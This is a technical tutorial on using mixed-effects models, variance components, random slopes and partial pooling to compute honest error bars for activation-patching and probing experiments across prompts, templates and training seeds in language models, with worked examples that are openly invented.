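# Mixed-effects models for interpretability experiments across prompts, models and seeds

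## What patching and probing experiments measure, and what they repeat

A mixed-effects model is a regression for data that come in groups, such as many answers from each of forty people. It combines fixed effects and random effects. Fixed effects are coefficients for factors whose specific levels the claim is about. Random effects are deviations for individual sampled units, such as one person or one test sentence, and the analyst assumes they come from a distribution. Psychologists and ecologists routinely use these models. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, also yields grouped data, because researchers measure the same quantity over many prompts, many sentence templates and, less often, several separately trained networks. They usually report one average. Whether a mixed-effects model would change their conclusions depends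 on what the experiments measure and what they repeat.

The networks studied are mostly transformer language models. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total. The activations of a head or layer are the numbers it computes for a given text. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

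### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, with the answer "Paris". The Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one, with the answer "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

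1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the output of one component, say one attention head, with the value stored from the clean run.

If the patched output moves towards "Paris", the head carries information that separates the two prompts. The usual yardstick is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To make prompts comparable, Zhang and Nanda rescale it:

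normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The effect is 3.5 divided by 7, or 0.5, so patching this head restored half of the gap. Zero means the patch did nothing and one means full restoration, but values outside that range also occur, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. They are most likely where the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is close to zero. A few such prompts can dominate an average of per-prompt ratios.

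Any later regression adds effects together, so the scale on which they are measured matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most patching effects are roughly additive in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere. The direction of the patch also matters, because copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it.

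Researchers repeat the patched run for every head and every prompt pair, then use the resulting maps to assemble circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that they claim carry out some behaviour. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper called this task indirect-object identification and traced it to 26 heads, mainly with a refinement of patching in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen later components. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference between the right and the wrong name averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

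### Learned directions and probes

Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), is patching along a learned direction. In its simplest form, it learns a single direction **a**, of length one, in the space of activations. If **b** is the activation for one sentence and **s** the activation for a second, the patch replaces **b** with **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**, which changes only the component along **a**. Gradient descent adjusts **a** until the patched output matches the answer for the second sentence, while the language model's weights stay frozen. Because the direction is fitted, it needs to be tested on new sentences. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, fitted each direction on 400 examples and tested it on 100 others.

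A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher collects the activations at some layer for sentences whose subject is known to be singular or plural, fits a linear classifier to some of them, and reports its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Arora and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by taking the probe's weight vector as the direction **a** in the patching formula. In a Pythia model with one billion parameters (Pythia is a family of openly released models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters), the average effect, a log odds ratio, was 3.66 for probe directions, 10.74 for directions from alignment search and 0.03 for random ones. But alignment search can also make a model produce arbitrary pairings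 of input and output. After they discounted each method by its success on such pairings, probes scored higher than alignment search, at 4.24 versus 3.34.

### The results as one table

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends keeping results in one large data frame with a row for each patching experiment. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ran a study that fits this layout well. They took ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in random seed and, among other tasks, put the same 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts through each, exchanging all 144 heads one at a time. At the final checkpoint of each run that makes 1.44 million rows. With a smaller sibling, Pythia-70M, added, such a table might begin as follows (the effects are invented):

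| Prompt pair | Template | Model | Pretraining seed | Component | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | A | Pythia-160M | 160M, run 1 | layer 8, head 3 | 0.41 |
| 001 | A | Pythia-160M | 160M, run 1 | layer 8, head 4 | 0.02 |
| 002 | A | Pythia-160M | 160M, run 1 | layer 8, head 3 | 0.36 |
| 090 | B | Pythia-160M | 160M, run 1 | layer 8, head 3 | 0.12 |
| 001 | A | Pythia-160M | 160M, run 2 | layer 8, head 3 | −0.01 |
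| 001 | A | Pythia-70M | 70M, run 1 | layer 4, head 3 | 0.27 |

Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. One factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. In this table, prompt pairs are crossed with training runs, because every run is tested on pair 001. They are nested in templates, because pair 001 is made only from template A. If the table had a column for names, they would be roughly crossed with templates, since "Mary" can appear in any template.

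Training runs are nested in models, so "run 1" of the 70M model and "run 1" of the 160M model are different networks. The table gives the model size with each run because software will treat the two as one unit if both are coded only as "1".

Heads are nested in runs, so "layer 8, head 3" is not the same head in all ten runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, explains that the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, and nothing in training pushes head 3 of one run towards the function of head 3 in another. Averaging the effect of "layer 8, head 3" over ten runs therefore combines heads that may do different things. To compare runs, researchers have to match heads by what they do. Trott did so for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, by following the strongest such head in each run. These heads emerged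 at much the same point in training from run to run, while their position varied considerably more.

Some grouping columns are fixed effects rather than random effects. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) wrote four templates for each of seven English constructions, one for each combination of object animacy (animate or inanimate) and clause number (one or two). They chose those levels to study them specifically, so animacy and clause number are fixed effects, whereas the 400 sentences they drew for each evaluation are a sample.

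### Pretraining seeds, probe seeds and resampling seeds

A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the seeds in interpretability papers can belong to at least three largely unrelated generators.

The pretraining seed sets a model's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both together and released nine new runs at each of five model sizes, bringing the total to fifty with the original run at each size. They trained probes for seven linguistic tasks on every run and reported the mean and standard deviation over pretraining seeds. Each new seed requires a full training run. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model BERT 25 times and reported that each run used about 1,728 chip-hours on Google's specialised chips. Larger models need far more.

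A probe's seed sets its starting weights or determines which sentences go into the training half of the data. Alignment search also has a seed, which sets its random starting direction. Rerunning either method with a new seed takes little compute and leaves the language model unchanged.

The seed of a control or a resample determines a random draw in the analysis, such as the random direction used as a baseline, the noise that some researchers add to corrupt a prompt, or the prompts in a bootstrap sample.

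Training a probe with ten seeds on one model measures the same network ten times. Agreement among the results shows that the fitting procedure is stable, but it doesn't show how another training run of the model would have turned out. "Three seeds" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper specifies what the seeds varied. The checklist in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a question about the "factors of variability" that the error bars capture. The answer gives a mean and standard deviation over three seeds but doesn't specify the kind of seed. The corresponding answer in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is more useful because it identifies each sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many rarely active features) as the unit of variability.

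### Where the variation comes from

Repeating a patching measurement on the same prompt gives almost no variation, unlike in a psychology experiment, where a person's reading time for the same word changes from one reading to the next. A forward pass (one run of a model over a text) is arithmetic, and the same machine returns the same number each time it repeats one on the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a small test in which a graphics processor multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times with bit-for-bit identical results. Commercial services do return varying answers even with random sampling switched off, mainly because the number of requests processed together changes the order of additions, and so the rounding. In the half-precision arithmetic that He and colleagues used for the ten Pythia runs, a repeated intervention can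 come out differently on about one prompt pair in 1,000.

Experiments that sample text from the model, or corrupt prompts with random noise, are exceptions because their results vary randomly from run to run. In an ordinary patching study, though, the scatter around the average comes from differences between prompts, heads and models, not from measurement error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) formalize this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*: a component's effect can be computed exactly for one pair of prompts, but in circuit studies researchers want to estimate the mean of that effect over a distribution of pairs.

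Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits cluster by sentence format. The order of the two names makes a large difference in GPT-2, while smaller changes of wording do in Pythia. Prompts from one template therefore tend to resemble one another, and a thousand of them contain less information about the task as a whole than a thousand independently worded prompts would. Training runs also differ. The ten runs in He and colleagues' study are all between 91 and 99% accurate on the task, but in one of them, exchanging the most effective single head switched the model to the other prompt's answer for 99.4% of the pairs, while in another the best such exchange worked for only 23.6%.

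### What an error bar covers

When a paper reports a single average with an error bar, readers need to know which repetitions the bar covers and which target population the claim applies to. The target population is the set of prompts, models or seeds that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Papers often don't state it, and the same average can be used as an estimate for several populations.

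Wang and colleagues' average of 3.56 comes from 100,000 sentences, generated from 15 templates and run through GPT-2 small. It is an extremely precise estimate for that model on the sentences those templates can generate. As an estimate for English sentences of this kind however worded, it rests on only 15 templates, and filling them in more ways would barely improve it. As an estimate for what GPT-2's training recipe produces, it rests on a single run, and no method can estimate from one run how much runs vary. An error bar computed over the 100,000 sentences would be equally narrow in all three cases, but it would be right only for the sentences that the templates can generate.

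Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular trained network, from the procedure that produced it. Their 25 BERTs support claims about the procedure, which the original BERT alone cannot do. Generalizing beyond a single procedure is harder to justify. Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would be, given that they differ in architecture, data and initial weights, and finds no settled answer. Adding a second model family to a study is good practice, but two families that happened to be available for download are hardly a random sample.

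A wider population is not always the right target, since someone auditing a deployed system wants to know about that system, not about versions that other pretraining seeds might have produced. The model is then fixed and only the prompts are a sample, as in the audit of seven instruction-tuned models by He and colleagues. They drew a new prompt pair for every live test, and the resulting guarantee applies to the named model and the distribution the pairs came from. It extends to users' own phrasings only as far as that distribution resembles them.

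## How a mixed-effects model changes the uncertainty of a patching result

Suppose a researcher has several training runs of one model and several sentence templates. In every run the researcher patches the attention head that does a given job, using prompts from every template, and records one effect per prompt. A mixed-effects model splits each effect into parts that belong to the run, the template and the prompt:

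effect(s, t, i) = μ + a(s) + b(t) + c(s, t) + e(s, t, i)

- effect(s, t, i) is the patching effect for prompt i, made from template t, in the run with pretraining seed s.
- μ is the average effect over all the seeds and templates in the target population. It is the only fixed effect.
- a(s) is the random intercept of seed s, the amount by which effects in that run tend to lie above or below μ.
- b(t) is the random intercept of template t.
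- c(s, t) is the interaction, a deviation peculiar to one template in one run. It would be large if some runs handled one sentence format with a different head.
- e(s, t, i) is the residual, meaning whatever remains. Here that is variation between prompts, with almost no measurement error.

The analyst assumes that the deviations of each kind come independently from a distribution with mean zero and its own variance. That leaves only μ and four variances to estimate, however many runs and templates there are. The course text *Mixed and Hierarchical Models* gives the example of incomes in about 3,200 US counties. A model with a random intercept for every county has just three parameters: the overall mean, the variance between counties and the variance within them. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the patching model takes one line:

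`effect ~ 1 + (1 | seed) + (1 | template) + (1 | seed:template)`

### The variance of an average

Let S be the number of seeds, T the number of templates and n the number of prompts in each combination of seed and template, or cell. The average of all S × T × n effects is

average = μ + mean of the a's + mean of the b's + mean of the c's + mean of the e's

There are only S different a's, however many prompts each run receives. The mean of S independent deviations has a variance equal to the variance of one deviation divided by S, and the same goes for the other three means. Because the four means are independent of one another, their variances add:

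Var(average) = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(template)/T + σ²(seed × template)/(S × T) + σ²(prompt)/(S × T × n)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. The four σ² values are the variance components, which add up to the variance of a single measurement. The number of prompts per cell appears only in the denominator of the last term, so adding prompts can shrink that term toward zero but doesn't change the seed and template terms.

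The formula assumes new prompts in every cell. If you reuse the same prompts in every run, as He and colleagues did, you also need to add a random intercept for prompt. Its variance is divided by the number of distinct prompts, T × n, and added to the sum.

When every cell holds the same number of prompts, simple arithmetic gives the variance components. Every run uses the same templates, so template deviations shift all the run averages equally. If there is no interaction, the variance of the S run averages estimates σ²(seed) + σ²(prompt)/(T × n), and subtracting the small prompt term leaves the seed component. When cell sizes differ, software searches for the component values that make the data most likely. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variances, as *Mixed and Hierarchical Models* explains, so most programs default to a corrected version, restricted maximum likelihood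 (REML).

### Five seeds, ten templates and a thousand prompts

This example uses invented results from 5 seeds and 10 templates, with 20 fresh prompts for each seed-template pair, or 1,000 effects in all. The mean effect is 0.10. The standard deviation is 0.10 between seeds, 0.10 between templates and 0.20 between prompts, so the variance components are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. There is no interaction between seed and template.

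An analyst who treats the 1,000 effects as independent divides the total variance, 0.06, by 1,000 and takes the root, which gives 0.008. If seeds and templates are both random, the variance is 0.01/5 + 0.01/10 + 0.04/1,000, or 0.00304, and the standard error is 0.055, about seven times as large. To treat a factor as fixed is to drop its term from the sum, because the claim is then about exactly those levels. The choice of random factors therefore determines the error bar:

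| What the claim covers | Random factors | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear: all effects treated as independent | none specified | 0.008 | 0.085 to 0.115 |
| These five models, these ten templates, new prompts | neither | 0.006 | 0.088 to 0.112 |
| These five models, new templates | templates | 0.032 | 0.027 to 0.173 |
| New seeds, these ten templates | seeds | 0.045 | −0.025 to 0.225 |
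| New seeds and new templates | both | 0.055 | −0.027 to 0.227 |

The last three intervals extend more than the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side because five seeds or ten templates give only a rough estimate of a variance. The multipliers come from Satterthwaite's approximation, which the textbook chapter *Linear mixed models* recommends as easy and reasonably accurate. With seeds and templates both treated as random, the interval would include zero even at 1.96 standard errors, running from −0.008 to 0.208.

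From the same thousand numbers, we can therefore conclude that patching this head has a positive average effect in these five models on sentences of this general kind, but not that it does across models trained with the same recipe. Run averages that fit the example are −0.03, 0.04, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.23. Each has a standard error of only 0.014 for its own model on the ten templates, so there is little doubt about their mean. The effect in a sixth run is much less certain. Five values with this much scatter could quite easily come from a population of runs whose average effect is zero.

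The seed component also shows how much the effect varies between single runs. If the true μ is 0.10, the standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds implies that about one new run in six would show a negative effect. More data would narrow the interval around μ but wouldn't change that proportion.

Whether to treat a factor as random depends on the claim. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the language models that grade answers as fixed, because researchers usually pick them deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. Pretraining seeds are the easiest to treat as random, because a seed is an arbitrary draw. Templates are harder, because somebody wrote them. Treating them as random assumes they are a sample of the wordings that the claim covers, and the result is only as good as that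 assumption. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, warns that near-identical paraphrases of grading instructions hide variation, while paraphrases that alter the task inflate it. Similarly, ten templates that differ only in the verb would produce a small template variance component, even if the result varied much more across other sentences.

The two kinds of error bar also differ in real experiments. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compared two methods on a gaze-direction task, using several training runs. At one setting, with three seeds, the interval for the difference between the methods excluded zero when computed by resampling images, but a test across seeds was far from significant. With five seeds, neither analysis showed a clear difference, and the method that had seemed better did better in only two of the five runs. At another setting, the interval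 across seeds was about six times as wide as the interval across images.

Seed variation isn't always so large. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) fitted a mixed-effects model to the accuracies from 9,000 training runs of three image classifiers, with random intercepts for the seed and for the configuration (learning rate, batch size and similar settings). Of the variance not explained by differences between methods, seeds accounted for about 1% and configurations for 79%. But these figures describe variation in accuracy, which can be stable while a model's internals vary, as in the ten Pythia runs of He and colleagues. Estimating the seed component of a patching effect requires measuring that effect in several training runs.

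### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, is the proportion of variance that lies between groups. If the five models in the example are treated as fixed, the template variance component is 0.01 and the prompt component is 0.04, so r = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. This is also the correlation between the effects of two prompts from the same template, because those effects share only the deviation b(t) and their covariance is therefore the template component.

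The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of a mean. Write V for the total variance. The part between groups is then rV and the part within groups (1 − r)V. With T groups of m observations each, the variance of the mean is

rV/T + (1 − r)V/(T × m) = V/(T × m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The naive formula gives a variance of only V/(T × m), so the design effect, which is the ratio of the correct variance to the naive one, is 1 + (m − 1)r. Each template in the example supplies 100 effects, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the average of 1,000 effects is as precise as an average of about 48 independent ones. When seeds are random too, each factor adds its own (m − 1)r term. The correlation is 0.01/0.06, or one sixth, for both factors, with 200 effects per seed and 100 per template. The design effect rises to 50.7, so the 1,000 effects are equivalent to about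 20 independent ones.

Because the correlation is multiplied by the group size, even a small correlation can greatly inflate the variance in a large experiment. With 100 prompts per template, a correlation of 0.05 inflates it about sixfold. As m grows, the effective number of independent observations approaches a ceiling of T/r. With Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, even 100,000 sentences would be equivalent to at most 75 independent ones for a claim about new templates.

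Groups of unequal size make the problem worse. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives the variance of a mean for two crossed factors with any pattern of group sizes. Each variance component is multiplied by its own ν and divided by the total number of observations. For templates, ν is the average number of observations that share a template with a given observation, counting itself. In the balanced example, ν is 100. If one template supplied 550 of the 1,000 effects and the other nine supplied 50 each, ν would be 325, and the template component would add as much variance to the mean as it would with only about three templates of equal size. The paper's example is a set of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, in which ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. An analysis that treats the ratings as independent underestimates the customer and film contributions to the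 variance by roughly these factors.

### Random slopes

Some researchers would rather model the raw outputs than the patching effect, for example the logit difference before and after the patch. Let x be 0 for the unpatched run and 1 for the patched one. Without the interaction, the model is

output = β₀ + a₀(s) + b₀(t) + p(s, t, i) + [β₁ + a₁(s) + b₁(t)] × x + error

The terms a₀, b₀ and p are random intercepts for the seed, the template and the prompt. They allow some models, templates and prompts to have higher logit differences throughout. The terms a₁ and b₁ are random slopes, which allow the patch to do more in some models and templates than in others. Subtracting the unpatched output from the patched one gives

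patched − unpatched = β₁ + a₁(s) + b₁(t) + difference between the two errors

All the intercepts cancel, leaving the model from the start of this section with β₁ in place of μ. A random intercept on a patching difference is therefore the same as a random slope on the raw outputs. This equivalence is exact for plain differences, but the two analyses can differ somewhat for normalised effects because the denominator varies from prompt to prompt.

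The equivalence exposes an easy mistake. An analyst who fits the raw outputs with random intercepts for seeds, templates and prompts, but no random slopes, has assumed that the patch does the same thing in every model and every template. In the worked example, that analysis would give a standard error of about 0.008 for the patch, as if there were no grouping at all. The paper could truthfully say that it used a mixed-effects model. The line of code that avoids this is

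`output ~ patched + (1 + patched | seed) + (1 + patched | template) + (1 | prompt)`

The same thing happens with data on people. *Linear mixed models* analyses 382 measurements of speech from 27 participants and 16 test items, with random intercepts only. The software gives the overall level 28 degrees of freedom, close to the number of participants. It gives the effect of the experimental condition 342, close to the number of measurements, because the model has no term for variation in that effect between participants. The chapter reports no detectable variation of this kind, so omitting the term is probably harmless there, but a patching study would need to check for such variation.

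Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, simulated experiments to measure how often leaving out random slopes leads to false positives. In each experiment, 24 subjects responded to 12 or 24 items, and every item appeared in both conditions. The effect of the condition varied across subjects and items but averaged zero. At the 5% significance level, models with only random intercepts gave false positives in 44% of the experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. Adding random slopes reduced the rate to about 6%. Activation patching has the same structure, since the researcher measures every prompt with and without the patch.

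Leaving out the random slope produces more false positives as the number of observations per cell grows. In *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) simulated 24 units split between two groups, with every unit tested in both conditions. This design corresponds to testing whether a patch has a larger effect in one architecture than in another. Without the random slope, the false positive rate rose from 17% to 27% to 40% as observations per cell increased from 4 to 8 to 16. With the slope included, the rate stayed at 6%.

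Researchers disagree about how many random slopes to include when an experiment manipulates several things at once. Barr and colleagues recommend every slope that the design allows. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, object that such models can be too complex for the data to support. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, weigh protection from false positives against the loss of power to detect real effects. This disagreement largely doesn't apply to a simple patching study, because the patch is the only manipulation and its slopes for seed and template determine whether the result generalizes.

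### Planning a study from its variance components

Once a pilot study has supplied the variance components, the formula for the standard error can be run with other numbers of seeds, templates and prompts. This is the main tool of generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing that uses mixed-effects models to ask how far a score depends on the particular raters, questions or occasions behind it. Its practitioners call the estimation of the components a G-study and the projection to new designs a D-study. For the worked example, with seeds and templates both random, the projections are:

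| Seeds | Templates | Prompts per cell | Effects to measure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 200 | 0.041 |

Doubling the prompts does not visibly reduce the standard error. Doubling the seeds cuts it to 0.045, and if the mean effect stayed at 0.10, the 95% interval would then just exclude zero. The design with 200 effects has a smaller standard error than all the larger ones. But seeds are the hardest thing to add in a patching experiment, and anyone who relies on van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia collection is limited to ten. If the claim concerns only the models at hand, the standard error is easy to reduce, since writing ten more templates would cut it from 0.032 to 0.023.

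If template t has only one prompt in run s, the interaction c(s, t) and the residual e(s, t, i) always occur together, and no analysis can separate them. Barr and colleagues make the same point about subjects who see each item only once. This doesn't affect the standard error of the present study, because both components are divided by the same number, S × T, but it makes a later study harder to plan. Suppose a pilot with 5 seeds, 10 templates and one prompt per cell finds a combined variance of 0.04. If it is all variation between prompts, using 20 prompts per cell will cut its contribution to the squared standard error from 0.0008 to 0.00004. If it is all interaction, the contribution will stay at 0.0008. Two prompts per cell are enough to separate the components in principle, though more give a better estimate.

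Researchers who use language models to grade text already plan this way. Kishore's tutorial simulates three models grading 120 written requests, with four versions of the prompt and five runs for each combination of model and prompt. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt had an agreement of about 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. But the generalizability coefficient, which counts disagreement between models and between prompts as error, was only 0.74 for a single grade. Using five repeated runs raised it to 0.78, while using four grades spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

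Messing found a similar pattern in real data from AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which models judge whether answers are safe. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repetitions, cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the one-judge, one-prompt design. In simulations, Messing also found that naive 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals shrank while the variation between judges and prompts did not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for comparisons between systems: if judges disagree about which system is better, only more judges, not more test items, can reduce the resulting error.

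These projections depend on the estimated variance components, which are very uncertain when a pilot has few groups. In Kishore's example, the 95% interval for the variance between the three models runs from 0.02 to 4.1. It is therefore safer to compare designs over a range of plausible variance components than to rely on one projected standard error.

### Simpler ways to allow for grouping

The simplest way to get a defensible error bar without fitting a mixed-effects model is to average the effects within each unit and analyse the averages. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that this is mathematically equivalent to a mixed-effects model when the groups are of equal size, and recommends it as a first choice when only the group averages matter.

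The equivalence holds for one grouping factor at a time. In the worked example, averaging within seeds gives five numbers and a standard error of 0.045. This is correct for new seeds on the same ten templates, but it omits the template component because all five averages use the same templates. Averaging within templates gives 0.032 and omits the seed component. To include both, the analyst can add the two squared standard errors and subtract the prompt component's contribution, which is in both. This gives 0.00204 + 0.00104 − 0.00004 = 0.00304, and the square root is again 0.055.

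A cluster-robust standard error allows for correlation within groups without modelling its source. The analyst fits an ordinary regression, adds up the residuals within each group and computes the standard error from the spread of those sums. Versions for two crossed factors add two variances and subtract the overlap. Lin cautions that the conventional standard error tends to be too small with fewer than about 20 groups and suggests corrected versions as a check.

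The cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups. With ten templates, the analyst draws ten at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts from each, computes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the averages estimates the standard error. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn to choose between two names, resamples templates and then items within each chosen template, 10,000 times. It has only three or four templates per setting, so it also reports intervals from resampling only items and doesn't rely on either set alone.

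When two factors are crossed, the analyst has to resample both. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap arranges the data as a table, draws rows and columns independently, and keeps the entries where they meet. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data, but Owen showed that the pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates it only slightly when there are many rows and columns. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to any number of crossed factors. It also shows that randomly weighting individual observations instead of resampling them underestimates the variance as badly as the naive bootstrap does.

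Sellam and colleagues built the same idea into the Multi-Bootstrap, a tool for their 25 BERT models. It resamples pretraining seeds and test examples. For interventions that can be applied to any trained model, such as removing attention heads, it has a paired mode that keeps the altered and unaltered versions of a model together in each resample. Differences in overall performance between seeds then largely cancel, as the random intercepts do in a patching difference, so the uncertainty depends mainly on how much the intervention's effect varies.

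All three methods can give a valid error bar for μ. Their basic forms don't estimate the variance components, so they are less useful for planning the next study. They also don't produce the partially pooled estimates for individual heads or prompts that a mixed-effects model provides.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Some patching results are yes or no, for instance whether an exchange of heads switched the model to the other prompt's answer. Deviations that simply add up can then push a predicted probability below zero or above one. A generalized mixed-effects model avoids this by adding the deviations on the scale of log odds:

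log[probability/(1 − probability)] = μ + a(s) + b(t) + c(s, t)

The highest and lowest success rates among He and colleagues' runs, 99.4% and 23.6%, are 5.1 and −1.2 on the log-odds scale. A mixed-effects model on this scale has no separate residual variance, because the probability of success determines how much yes-or-no answers vary.

The variance components now describe variation in log odds, and their relative sizes can change. Messing analysed answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, on both the ordinary scale and the log-odds scale. Differences between questions accounted for 72% and 71% of the variance, respectively, but the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1% on the log-odds scale.

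The mixed-effects model also changes the meaning of μ, which now describes a typical run rather than the average over all runs. If μ is 3 and the standard deviation between seeds is 2, a patch succeeds 95% of the time in a typical run but only about 87% of the time on average over all runs, because the success rate can fall much further below 95% than it can rise above it. A paper that reports such a model needs to specify which percentage it gives.

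## How partial pooling changes estimates for individual heads, prompts and models

A researcher assembling a circuit needs an estimate for each head, and even a precise average over all heads is of little use for that. Complete pooling gives every head the overall average. No pooling gives each head its own average across prompts. Partial pooling, or shrinkage, gives each head a value between those two averages. Software for mixed-effects models routinely produces partially pooled estimates because the analyst has already assumed that the heads' deviations from the overall average come from one distribution.

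### The weight on a head's own data

Suppose the true effects of the heads have mean μ and standard deviation t. Within one head, the effects on single prompts have standard deviation s, and the researcher has tried n prompts. If the head's true effect is θ and its observed average is ȳ, a compromise has the form

estimate = μ + w(ȳ − μ)

where w lies between 0 (complete pooling) and 1 (no pooling). The error of this estimate has two parts:

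estimate − θ = w(ȳ − θ) − (1 − w)(θ − μ)

The difference ȳ − θ is sampling noise, with variance s²/n. The difference θ − μ is the head's real deviation from the average head, with variance t². The two are independent, so the expected squared error is

w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

A larger w lets in more noise, and a smaller w removes more of the real difference between heads. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best balance:

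w = t²/(t² + s²/n)

With one prompt per head, w equals the intraclass correlation. As n grows, w rises toward 1, and it is 0 if the heads do not differ. In practice, the software estimates μ, t and s from the same data.

Take two heads from a study with μ = 0.05, t = 0.1 and s = 0.4, in which the researcher happened to try one head on far more prompts than the other:

| Head | Prompts | Raw average | Standard error | Weight w | Partially pooled estimate |
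|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| B | 50 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Head A has the larger raw average, but partial pooling ranks head B first because true effects as large as 0.40 are rare in this population, and five prompts can easily give too high an average by chance. Ranking heads by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval would also put B first, since the interval starts at 0.05 for A and 0.19 for B. *ObserverBench* (2026) used a rule of this kind, with bootstrap intervals, to choose eight heads from 32 candidates. Such a rule makes it less likely that heads with noisy estimates are chosen, but it doesn't improve the estimates themselves.

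### The James-Stein estimator

The formula for w requires a value for t, which nobody knows in advance. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that takes the amount of shrinkage from the data. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain it for k quantities, each measured once as X with a noise variance of 1. Given any initial guess μ, the estimate for each quantity is

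μ + [1 − (k − 2)/S] × (X − μ)

where S is the sum of all k squared deviations (X − μ)². If k is at least 3, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The raw measurements have an expected total error of k. If the guess happens to be exactly right for every quantity, the James-Stein rule has an expected total error of 2.

Efron and Morris explain why the rule works by assuming that the true values come from a normal distribution with variance t². Then (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + t²), so the expression in square brackets estimates t²/(1 + t²), which is the weight w when s²/n = 1. If the analyst uses the average of the measurements as μ, k − 3 replaces k − 2.

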